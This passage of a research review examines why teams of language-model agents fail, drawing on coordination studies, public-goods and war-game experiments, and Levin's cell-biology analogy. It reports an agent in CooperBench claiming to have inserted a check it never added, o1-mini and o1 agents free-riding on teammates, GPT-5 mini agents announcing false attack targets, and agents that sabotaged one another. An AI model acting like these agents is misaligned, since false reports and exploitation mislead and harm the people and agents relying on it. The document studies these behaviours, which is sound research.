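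Ishfaq and Melo set aside 258 traces from AG2 because the supposed teammate was a program that only ran code and had no beliefs to track. Of the 242 traces they examined from the other frameworks, only 39 yielded a usable question, while 146 did not, 36 lacked a suitable teammate and 21 were ambiguous. Two annotators had agreed on 17 of 18 traces in a pilot, so the low yield is unlikely to be due to one annotator's personal judgment.

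The collapse of theory of mind therefore seems to explain only a minority of the failures labeled as misalignment. In many of the others, agents echoed their prompts, repeated the same questions and answers, or ran into contradictory settings in the framework. These failures weaken the claim about theory of mind, but they aren't evidence that the agents were cheating. In one AG2 run, an assistant explained several times that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and each time the program it was talking to replied with the same instruction to keep going. AG2 supplied 597 of the 1,642 Berkeley traces. If the other AG2 traces have this structure too, more than a third of the collection records one model talking to a program, with no second agent to exploit or be exploited by.

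Ishfaq and Melo also trained a small model on their 39 questions to see whether practice would make it better at tracking teammates. The training barely altered the model, which answered all 28 new questions the same way as before, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice helps.

### The collaboration tax

A cleaner way to isolate coordination is to take a problem that one agent can solve with all the facts and split the facts between two. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, did this with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. In the solo version, one agent saw the whole puzzle, answered it and had one chance to revise. In the paired version, two copies of the same model each saw part of the puzzle and exchanged up to 50 rounds of messages until one of them announced an answer. A program scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers ran each combination 50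 times. They define the tax as

tax = average score of one agent with all the facts − average score of the pair.

If a model scored 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair, the tax would be 0.3, a third of its solo score. The weakest models in the study lost roughly half their solo score, and the loss shrank as models became more capable. All 11 models lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path across a grid, where two agents may count squares from different corners without realising it. They lost less on questions about relations between things and least on puzzles with many constraints.

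To find where the conversations broke down, the researchers sorted 700 failure descriptions written by a language model into 16 themes, then grouped the themes into four stages. The agents must first ground their claims, stating only facts that one of them has. They must then query, asking the partner for whatever is missing, and integrate, setting out both halves of the facts and what follows from them before settling on an answer. Finally, the agent that receives a proposed answer must re-derive it by redoing the work.

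Suppose one agent has a list of the roads between some towns and the other knows which roads are closed. The pair could fail because the first agent invented a road or never asked about closures, because neither agent combined the two lists, or because the second agent accepted a route without tracing it. Failed pairs had problems more often than successful ones at every stage, and most had problems at two or more. Four human experts labelled 100 conversations and agreed only moderately about some stages, with kappas from 0.40 to 0.69, so the boundaries between stages are rough.

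The researchers then added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage. Together, these closed 38% (±14 points) of the gap between pairs and solo agents. Removing the instruction to re-derive reduced that share to about 10%, while removing the instruction to integrate made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues changed the procedure but not the stakes, and the pairs improved. This is better evidence against defection than any label in the Berkeley collection. It is not conclusive, because models may simply follow specific instructions better than general ones, and most of the gap remained under the new instructions. Two agents working on an artificial puzzle also differ greatly from a team that writes software for days.

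### Merging code and pooling facts

Anthropic has tested larger groups on longer work, using newer models than the Berkeley teams had. In its fantasy-game experiment of August 2026, swarms of 10 to 80 agents built one game over 12 hours. Agents added their work through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version of the code. At 80 agents, the swarms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share merged fell steeply as the swarms grew.

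Swarms of the later models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because the agents hardly worked together. Anthropic measured how much of each file other agents had written, and found that they had written little of the typical agent's files in these swarms. Only Sonnet 5 swarms shared files widely and still merged their work. Keeping files separate need not be selfish. Nothing in the experiment rewarded ownership, and staying out of other agents' files is a sensible way to avoid collisions when an agent can't predict what the others will do.

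Copies of one model can also collide because they have the same habits when they need to act differently. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. The drivers in the ambulance game failed for the opposite reason, because they needed to match but had different habits.

Anthropic also tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but further facts known to individual agents should have settled the matter in favour of the better one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent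 with all the facts was right almost every time.

Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. In effect, they pooled the misleading evidence and lost the rest. Human groups make the same mistake, because people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree on an option. Each agent voted for the option it preferred and had nothing to gain from the group choosing badly.

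Results like these fit Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will shrink as models improve. But Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. Coding experiments give this conjecture some support. In *CooperBench*, two agents each added a different but compatible feature to the same code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Sending messages helped the pairs avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly improve their success, because they tended to agree on where to edit but not on what the code should do. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

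The researchers read 50 of the failed runs closely. In 42% of them, the main cause was that an agent acted as though its partner were not doing the work the partner had clearly said it was doing. In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for instance by not answering a direct question. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a commitment, which is the nearest thing to cheating in these studies. One agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate copy and could not have known. But a task succeeded only if both features worked, so the agent that broke its promise failed too.

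*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often tried to keep their commitments and failed anyway. Sometimes they agreed on a sound design, but differences in variable names or line order stopped their changes from merging. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other. Each agent had a request from a different developer, and many pairs of requests required changes to the same code that clashed unless one design covered both. On these pairs, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time, while two agents that did not know of each other succeeded 16% of the time. Across the experiments in which two agents worked at the same time, 58% of the failures on these pairs were cases where each agent's work passed its own tests but no way of merging the two passed both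 sets of tests.

The best messaging system raised success to only 32%. When each agent also received its partner's request word for word, with an instruction to solve both together, success rose to 56%. This suggests that the agents had mostly lacked information that they failed to get through messages. But the instruction also gave each agent a wider goal, so the result supports the narrow-goals explanation about as well as it supports miscoordination.

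### Could these studies have caught a cheat?

The main objection is that the annotators coded behaviour, not motive. An agent that skips a check gets the same label whether it forgot, thought the check unnecessary or preferred to leave the work to someone else. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the Berkeley modes to over 1,600 failed runs of agents that could consult stronger models, but it does not treat the labels as showing that any particular consultation caused a failure.

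Agents that share a task can still have a motive to defect. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) argues that when a team shares one measure of success, each agent has a reason to free-ride, because it can reason less carefully and still benefit from the others' work. An agent might also withhold what it has learned or pass its tasks to a teammate.

The Berkeley shares allow a rough test of this. An agent that shirks should do too little. Stopping too early, checking incompletely, not asking for clarification and withholding information all fit that pattern, and together they make up 22% of the failures. Some agents that reasoned one way and acted another may also have been only pretending to work, and counting every such case brings the total to 35%. So even on a very suspicious reading, shirking leaves about two thirds of the failures unexplained. The two most common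 modes, repeating finished steps and not recognising that the task is over, both involve doing too much, and they account for 28% of the failures.

The argument that agents free-ride also requires that they have a reason to avoid effort. Nothing in the Berkeley researchers' descriptions of their teams suggests that agents were penalized for the text they produced. Training might have left the models with a preference for short work, but then they would also skimp when working alone. A free-rider would slacken only when a teammate could cover for it, so comparing how carefully a model checks its work alone and in a team would be a better test than any label.

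Some evidence suggests that willingness to cooperate matters even on shared tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between how cooperative models are and how well their teams do scientific work. This link is hard to interpret because a model that follows instructions well might both cooperate more and do better science.

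The lack of individual payoffs is a more serious limitation than the missing motives. When team members cannot get ahead of one another, they have little reason to defect, so a researcher who studies only such teams will find little defection, however selfish the models might be elsewhere. The high failure rates show that a team can fail very often without any defection, but not how the same models would behave if they could gain by holding back or if their goals clashed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another. Yadav and colleagues even found agents that withheld information when they had nothing to lose by helping and their instructions favoured it.

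## The case that agents defect

To see whether agents will defect, researchers have to put them in situations where they can gain by defecting. Economists have long used simple games to do this with people, and researchers now run the same games with language models.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, and the common pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the agents split it equally.

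| What happens in the round | Each contributor ends with | Each agent that keeps its tokens ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Six contribute 20, one keeps 20 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| One contributes 20, six keep 20 | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

With seven players, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes. An agent that maximizes its own tokens will therefore keep all 20, and seven such agents end the round with 20 each instead of the 32 each they would have if all contributed everything.

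### Reasoning models that stopped contributing

Guzman Piedrahita's team also gave the agents a way to defend cooperation. At the start of each of 15 rounds, an agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pot. Every agent also received 20 further tokens each round. In one group, members could spend these on one another after seeing who had contributed what. A token spent on punishment took three from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave its target one. Members of the other group kept theirs. An agent earned 52 tokens a round under full cooperation and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so they could not track a particular free-rider from one round to the next.

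In each game, all seven agents were copies of the same model. Four of the models were conventional, and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of these, o3-mini, ran at three levels of effort. In the table, a choice is free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding choices | Tokens earned per round | Pattern over the game |
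|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | Cooperation grows |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | Cooperation grows |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | Cooperation grows |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | Cooperation grows |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | Hardly changes |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 | Hardly changes |
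| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 | Defection grows |

Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini on high effort played only one each because they were expensive. On average, Llama gave slightly more than the 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment Guzman Piedrahita's team adapted.

The decline in cooperation among o1-mini agents is the best single piece of evidence for defection. One agent began in the group with punishment and contributed 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it finished the round about 11 tokens down. It moved to the other group and contributed nothing, explaining that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". It was still free-riding in round 10, and by then the agents around it also contributed little or nothing. But an o3-mini agent on medium effort contributed exactly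 10 tokens in all 15 rounds, including the last, after which nobody could reward or punish it.

Free-riding explains only part of the low earnings. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment also removes three from the target, and all four are lost. Given what they contributed, the agents running o3-mini on high effort would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. In that one game, punishment reduced the group's earnings by more than twice as much as the failure to contribute fully did.

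Reasoning models also differ from conventional ones in other ways, so Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied the amount of reasoning in a single model. GPT-4o played one round in a group of four, in which each player either kept 100 points or contributed them to a pot that doubled. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. In one trial, the steps it wrote included ensuring its self-interest, which its instructions had not mentioned.

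Li and Shirado found that reasoning made models less cooperative in four model families, but to very different degrees. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, while its reasoning version contributed in 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without reasoning and 93 with it. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model selfish, and something in how Anthropic trained Claude may have preserved its cooperation.

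### Hundreds of agents

These groups were small, partly because querying a model for every move is expensive. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this expense by having models write each strategy once. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described each strategy in words and then turned it into a short program that played the game. Half of the prompts asked for a collective strategy or used a synonym such as "altruistic", and the other half asked for a selfish one or used a synonym such as "opportunistic". This produced 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a game in which at least half of the players must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared stock that can run out.

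In their public goods game, each player contributes one unit or keeps it, and the pot is doubled and split equally. The temptation to keep the unit increases with group size, because a contributor gets back a third of its unit in a group of six but only a thirty-second in a group of 64.

Willis's team mixed collective and selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256. Groups generally did worse as the selfish share rose. In the public goods game, groups running Claude's or GPT's programs collapsed once the collective share fell to about 40%, while groups running Gemini's did fairly well even when every program was selfish.

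The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran on one of the three models and had one of the two attitudes. After each set of games, every user looked at another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(other user's payoff − own payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user whose peer had done better by 0.2 would copy the peer 55% of the time, and one whose peer had done worse by 0.2 would still do so 45% of the time. The pull towards successful assistants was therefore weak in any one generation, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations.

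With groups of four, 40% of users still had collective assistants at the end of the public goods game. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), the groups scored 65%. With groups of 64, only 11% of users had collective assistants and the score was 4%. The other two games also went badly in the larger groups. Cooperation survives better in small groups because some of them happen to contain only collective assistants, and these groups earn so much that other users copy them.

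### Agents that say one thing and do another

An agent can also gain at others' expense by misleading them. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini into a war game of up to 40 turns. Each agent built factories and armies and could attack its neighbours to seize their factories. Armies and polluting factories used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore it. An agent could win by surviving to the end alongside others or by eliminating everyone else.

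In most versions of the game, agents announced each turn whom, if anyone, they would attack on the next. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did. The announcements were false 44% of the time when the instructions didn't mention lying and 65% of the time when the instructions permitted it.

These figures probably overstate the amount of lying, because Bhandary's team counted every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie. An agent that sincerely planned an attack but dropped the plan when it saw its neighbour's new army would count as a liar. The most harmful kind of lie, promising peace and then attacking, made up only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements, though this share would also be low if agents rarely promised peace. When agents were allowed to lie, most of the increase in mismatches came from naming one target and attacking another,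 which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. This looks strategic, but the agents were rivals in a war and had no common project to betray.

### The argument and its weakest step

The case for defection rests on three premises:

1. The agents understand the game.
2. They are able to cooperate.
3. They choose their own gain over the group's.

If all three are true of an agent, it defects by definition. The agents could cooperate, since contributing only requires writing one number in a reply, and Llama agents with the same rules and information contributed almost everything they had.

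There is also good evidence that at least some agents understood the game. The o1-mini agent was right that keeping its tokens paid more. An o1-preview agent worked out that it would profit by contributing if it were alone in its group, since it would get back all 1.6 tokens for each one it put in.

But a model can understand a game without acting on that understanding. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. If each player contributed a fair share of 20 units, each would keep 20. If nobody contributed, each would keep 40 when there was no risk and an average of 20 when the risk was one half, so contributing made sense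 only if the risk was at least one half.

Several of the five models that Huynh's team tested correctly identified which strategy earned more, and updated their answer when the risk changed, but their contributions barely changed. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero, which helped nobody because the pool returned nothing. These models seem to have contributed a fair share out of habit. In a game where that habit benefited the group, a researcher could easily mistake it for goodwill. Similarly, a model that kept its tokens out of habit could appear to have chosen to defect.

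It is therefore hardest to show that the agents chose their own gain. The reasons that Guzman Piedrahita's agents gave provide some evidence. GPT-4o, which the team used to sort these explanations, classified 28.3% of the defecting model's contribution decisions as intended free-riding, compared with 0.1% of the cooperative models'. But when explaining their choice of group, about 94% of both kinds of agent mentioned maximising their payoff. One Llama agent wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. This is false for a single round but could be true over many if contributors receive rewards. So some of the cooperators were pursuing tokens as much as the defectors were, and either misjudged how to get them or planned further ahead.

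### Whether the prompts made the agents selfish

If an agent keeps its tokens because someone assigned it a selfish goal, the experiment shows only that models can follow instructions.

This objection invalidates some of the evidence. Willis's team asked for selfish strategies outright, so the selfish programs don't show what the models would have done unprompted. The agents in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), a prisoner's dilemma study, were told to "Maximize your cumulative payoff". Bhandary's team did not tell its agents to be selfish, but it let them win by eliminating everyone else.

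The objection has less force against the two studies from 2025. Li and Shirado told their models that the preferable strategy was uncertain, and Guzman Piedrahita's team deliberately gave theirs no goal. But the agents in the second study still saw their running total, their payoff in earlier rounds and their rank among the players. People try to win at Monopoly without being told to, and a model trained on a great deal of text about games may treat a score the same way. The selfish goal would then come from the model's guess about what the experimenter wanted. A guessed goal is weaker than an assigned one, but it is also weaker than a wish to get ahead of teammates that the model would bring to any job.

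Huynh's team tested how assigning a goal affects the models' contributions. The basic prompt favoured cooperation, since it called the loss a disaster and said that the group "must" reach the target. Replacing this with neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but adding that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" did for most of the models. With that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little when the risk was low and a fair share when it was high, as a player that cared only about money might. Most of these models therefore behaved selfishly only when instructed to, and not consistently even then.

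These models are much newer than those in the 2025 studies, but this does not show that the problem with reasoning models has gone away. Two of the five, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, ran without reasoning, the condition in which Li and Shirado's models cooperated most.

### Wording, language and the choice of model

Small changes in the prompt often affect a model's behavior more than they should if it had a settled wish for its own gain. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes prisoner's dilemma experiments in which researchers multiplied every payoff by 10 or by 0.1, without changing which choice was better. Defection was very common when the stakes were smallest, but Mistral Large defected more as the stakes rose. Models that did well in English tended to do badly in Vietnamese, and the reverse. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*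 (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of wording was sometimes as large as the difference between models.

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) found that the sentence introducing a pre-filled answer can matter more than the choice of model. Their models had to choose how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a shared good, and the prompt already contained a number. One version described the number as a default and said the model could select whatever it preferred, while another presented it as the system's suggestion. The same model could follow the number under one wording and ignore it under another. However, the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models, and models that reason before answering may be less sensitive to wording.

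Some differences between models do persist when the game is reworded. Guzman Piedrahita's team rewrote its game as a community project, and Llama still never free-rode. o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of choices, and the team concluded that wording did not drive the behaviour. That conclusion seems too strong, since the share fell by a third and the new figure came from a single game. The new prompt also told agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated. The team's other checks are more convincing. When it changed the multiplier, the cost and effect of punishment, or the number of tokens, o1-mini free-rode in at least half of its choices every time, and Llama in no more than 7%. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that models in a social dilemma divided into egotists and altruists, and that this division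 was stable across all the prompts tried.

Even so, a model that cooperates in one game may not cooperate in another. DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in the 15-round game with rewards and punishments, but it contributed in only 23 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's single-round game. Calling it a cooperator or a defector without naming the game would be misleading. Schaal's bacteria similarly cheated some partners but not others.

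### Do the defectors exploit cooperators?

If every agent in a group keeps its tokens, the group has failed to cooperate, but no agent has cheated, because there is nobody to exploit. To find cheating, researchers have to mix defectors with cooperators.

Li and Shirado did this with groups of four that played ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 free-rode on GPT-4o's contributions and so earned more than GPT-4o, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. By the biologists' definition, o1 looks like a cheat, because it earned more than its partners and left them with less than they would have earned in an all-GPT-4o group.

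But this is a low bar in games of this type. Huynh's team proves that in its game, a player who contributes less than another in the same group earns more, unless a catastrophe is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. The same holds whenever players get equal shares of a pot, so a broken program that never contributed would also look like it was cheating. An agent that was really exploiting its partners should contribute less when they are generous. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, o1 did the opposite and contributed more often than it had at first, while GPT-4o contributed less and less. In groups with two copies of each model, the contribution rate ended below one half.

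Huynh's team gave each of its five models an easy chance to free-ride. The model played with five scripted partners that always contributed 4 units, enough to reach the target without its help. A free-rider would have kept all 40 of its own units, but none of the models consistently did so. In games with scripted partners, two of them kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

Willis's selfish programs came closer to exploitation, although they had instructions to be selfish. GPT's most typical selfish program keeps its unit at first and contributes only after at least half of the other players have done so for two rounds in a row. It always keeps its unit in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Selfish programs from all three models almost always defected in that round. In the simulation with 512 users, the selfish programs also spread, because users copied whoever earned more.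 This is the closest these studies come to a biological cheat, with copying by users in place of reproduction.

Selection of this kind doesn't always favour the player that gives least. Huynh's team also simulated imitation, using payoffs from games between its models. When the whole population was a single group of six, the lowest contributor won because it always earned more than the others in its group. When players came from a larger population and met in random groups, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Users there also compare a free-rider with players in other groups, so the harm it does to its own group counts against it.

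### Agents with separate owners

Defenders of this view can accept that the selfish goal was assigned and reply that agents will be assigned selfish goals outside the laboratory too. Willis and colleagues describe many AI assistants that share one online service with a limit on total requests. Each assistant works for a different user, and none can negotiate with the others. An assistant serves its own user well by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do so, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants also make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users can choose only their assistant's general attitude. In a similar real case, programs collecting training data for AI companies accidentally overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline.

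This is a good reply to the complaint that the experiments are artificial. If the owners have different interests, selfish instructions are a realistic part of the design, and the imitation study gives some reason to think that users will drift towards them. The study is a simulation, and Willis and colleagues point out that it leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. But the drift requires only that users notice whose assistant is doing well, not that any of them be malicious.

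The reply also changes what the evidence supports. If an assistant overuses a service because its owner told it to put the owner first, then the owner defected, if anyone did. Hammond and colleagues would call this conflict, and training the model to be more cooperative might not help, because owners could prefer a model that did as they asked. Limiting each user's requests, or charging for them, would probably help more. The data-collecting programs may not have involved any defection, since nothing suggests they weighed the websites' interests against their own.

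The reply also doesn't apply to teams like those of Cursor and Carlini, in which every agent works for the same owner and nobody has asked any of them to outdo the others. For such teams, the games are evidence only if agents seek their own gain even in work that doesn't reward it. The clearest signs that agents seek their own gain come from o1-mini and o1, in games that displayed a score.

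## The case that agents pursue goals of too small a scope

An agent can take more than its share without preferring its own gain to the group's. Suppose an agent has to speed up one part of a program and can draw on a computing budget. It has no information in its context that other agents need the same budget, so it uses all of it and its teammates run out. They are left as badly off as o1-mini's teammates were when it kept its tokens, but this agent never chose between its own interests and theirs.

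This view comes mainly from Michael Levin's work on cells. Levin approaches cancer by asking how large an outcome the cell is working towards, while biologists who treat cancer as cheating ask what the cell gains by harming the body.

### Cells that share a target

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) defines an agent as anything that monitors some condition and acts to keep it at a preferred value, so a thermostat is a very simple agent. Agents differ in the size of the largest goal they can pursue, in space and in time. Levin calls this size the cognitive light cone, and this report calls it goal scope. Goal scope is different from how far an agent can perceive. For example, a patient may feel a tumour but have no way to control it.

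A single cell regulates small things, such as its acidity and food supply, but connected cells can regulate much larger ones. If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a leg, the remaining cells rebuild exactly the missing part, wherever the cut was, and then stop. No single cell could detect when the leg is complete, so the group must somehow hold a target and compare the leg with it.

Levin's explanation is electrical. Every cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, and gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between cells, often join neighbouring cells. Joined cells affect one another's voltage, so a tissue can hold a pattern of voltages that no single cell contains. In Levin's account, this pattern is the target, and the cells divide, move and specialise until the tissue matches it.

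Flatworms provide some of the best evidence for stored targets. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, describe how a flatworm fragment regrows a head where its cells are most depolarised, meaning that the voltage across their membranes is smallest. A drug that opens chloride channels produces two such regions, and the worm grows two heads. Two-headed worms keep regenerating with two heads although their genes are unedited, so something other than the DNA sequence must record how many heads to build.

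Cancer genes or lasting stress can cut a cell off from this network, shrinking its goals to feeding, moving and dividing. Lyons and colleagues write that cancer cells "are not more selfish than normal cells, they just have smaller selves". In their account, a healthy cell is also self-interested, but its connections extend that interest to the state of the tissue.

Isolated groups of cells can still pursue goals larger than a single cell's. If a researcher scratches a very early bird embryo so that islands of cells lose contact, each island starts to build its own embryo, and the result can be conjoined twins. The cells within each island still cooperate. Similarly, a group of agents that loses contact with the rest of its team might work well together on the wrong goal.

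### What the frog experiments found

Levin's laboratory has tested the electrical account in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In most of these experiments, researchers inject the messenger RNA of a cancer gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo, try to prevent tumour-like growths by changing the voltage of cells, and later count the embryos that have growths. Most cancer cells have voltages between 0 and −40 millivolts, according to *The electrical tumor microenvironment* (2026), whereas normal specialised cells have voltages between about −40 and −100. The treatments therefore make the voltage more negative.

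Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, changed the membrane voltage of cells far from those that carried the cancer gene. The number of embryos with growths fell by 29% for one gene and by at least 35% for another. Many embryos had no visible growth even though the cancer gene's protein was present, so a signal from elsewhere in the body must have countered its effect.

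Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, changed the voltage of the cancer-gene cells themselves, using proteins that move ions when light shines on them. After 24 hours of light, two of these proteins reduced the number of embryos with growths by 32% and 31%. When the researchers turned on the light only after growths had formed, 31% more embryos returned to normal than without light. This supports the claim that cancerous behaviour can be reversible. But the growths were caused by messenger RNA, which doesn't alter a cell's DNA, so they lacked the permanent mutations of a human tumour.

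McMillen and Levin describe an experiment that made a tadpole's pigment cells behave much like melanoma without using a cancer gene. Briefly disturbing the voltage of a small group of "instructor" cells caused the pigment cells to multiply, change shape and invade the blood vessels and brain. A treatment might convert 70% of the tadpoles, but within any one tadpole either every pigment cell changed or none did. Cells can evidently start behaving like cancer without DNA damage. These cells are harder to describe as having dropped out of the collective, because they all changed together in response to a signal from other cells.

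The most direct test of whether the growths disconnect from the body went against Levin's account. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) injected two dyes along with the cancer gene, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five embryos they checked, the small dye had spread from the growth into the rest of the body, so the growths still had working connections.

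The researchers then blocked gap junctions with a faulty version of the protein that forms them. If cells became cancerous because they lost their connections, this should have produced more growths. Instead, the share of embryos with growths fell from 35% to about 28% when the junctions were blocked in the half of the embryo with the cancer gene, to about 29% when they were blocked everywhere, and to about 20% when they were blocked only in the opposite half. Adding junctions, throughout the embryo or only in the opposite half, raised the share by 6 to 11 percentage points.

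This result surprised Chernet, Fields and Levin, who suggested that the left and right halves of an embryo exchange signals that restrain growth, and that a half with blocked junctions sends a stronger signal. Their model correctly predicted that the direction would matter. Blocking junctions on the opposite side, left to right, reduced the rate of growths to 20.5%, while blocking them on the opposite side, back to belly, left it at 32.4%, close to the usual rate. So connections clearly affect tumours, but more connection doesn't always mean fewer tumours.

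Other evidence is also mixed. Mice that lack one gap-junction protein develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours, but some melanoma cells make more of a gap-junction protein as they spread. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (2026) describes abnormal voltage as a consequence of cancer genes and, only in some contexts, a cause of cancerous behaviour. Voltage might also affect tumours without any body-wide target. Chernet and Levin traced its effect to butyrate, a small molecule that changes which genes a cell uses, so their treatment may simply have switched off growth.

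### Incentives and knowledge

Lyons and colleagues extend the account to economies and to AI using the economic concept of an externality, an effect on someone who did not agree to it. In their example, Alice gets $10 of value from noisy parties that cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are perfectly rational, Bob pays Alice, say, $15 to stop, and each is $5 better off. If the parties are worth more to Alice than sleep is to Bob, he rationally puts up with the noise. Bob chooses the outcome in both cases, so perfectly rational people would never suffer an externality.

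Lyons and colleagues define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but that the agent cannot regulate. By this definition, cancer is an externality within a body, because the tumour harms the body and the body cannot control it. Lyons and colleagues attribute the externalities that real people suffer to limited goal scope.

They divide the difficulty of forming a collective into two problems. In the incentive problem, the parts have no reason to adjust to one another. In the knowledge problem, the parts don't know what is happening to the others, so they couldn't adjust even if they had a reason to. An agent that defects has an incentive problem, and many of the miscoordinating agents in the Berkeley traces had a knowledge problem.

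Lyons and colleagues argue that a single mechanism can solve both problems. They call the distance between a system and its goal "stress", and think cells pass it to one another. The receiving cell cannot distinguish a neighbour's stress from its own, so it changes its behaviour until the stress goes away. Prices work similarly. If your bread goes mouldy and you buy another loaf, you push the price up very slightly, and other shoppers buy a little less without knowing about the mould.

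This example also shows the limits of information. The other shoppers buy less because bread now costs them more. If the shop had put up a notice about your mouldy loaf, they would have learned more about your problem and probably done nothing. Messages between language-model agents are more like the notice than the price. Each is text, usually with the sender's name, and an agent can easily treat what it describes as someone else's problem. Better messages can therefore solve the knowledge problem, but they solve the incentive problem only for agents that already care about the shared goal.

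For AI, Lyons and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about instilling the right values in each system and more about connecting systems to signals such as prices. They propose markets in which AI systems would trade on what people need to do to bring about good behaviour, which would give the systems a reason to reveal what they believe. They offer no experiments with AI agents. Their definition also permits a remedy that leaves each worker caring only about its own subtask. If a lead agent reliably caught and reversed every harmful action, the team as a whole would be regulating those actions.

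### When the rules leave no way to cooperate

Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that too much control can cause a cancer-like state. He describes each part of a system by the set of policies, or ways of behaving, that let it do its job. If A is this set for one part and B for another, the two can act as one only if

A ∩ B ≠ ∅,

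meaning that at least one policy belongs to both sets.

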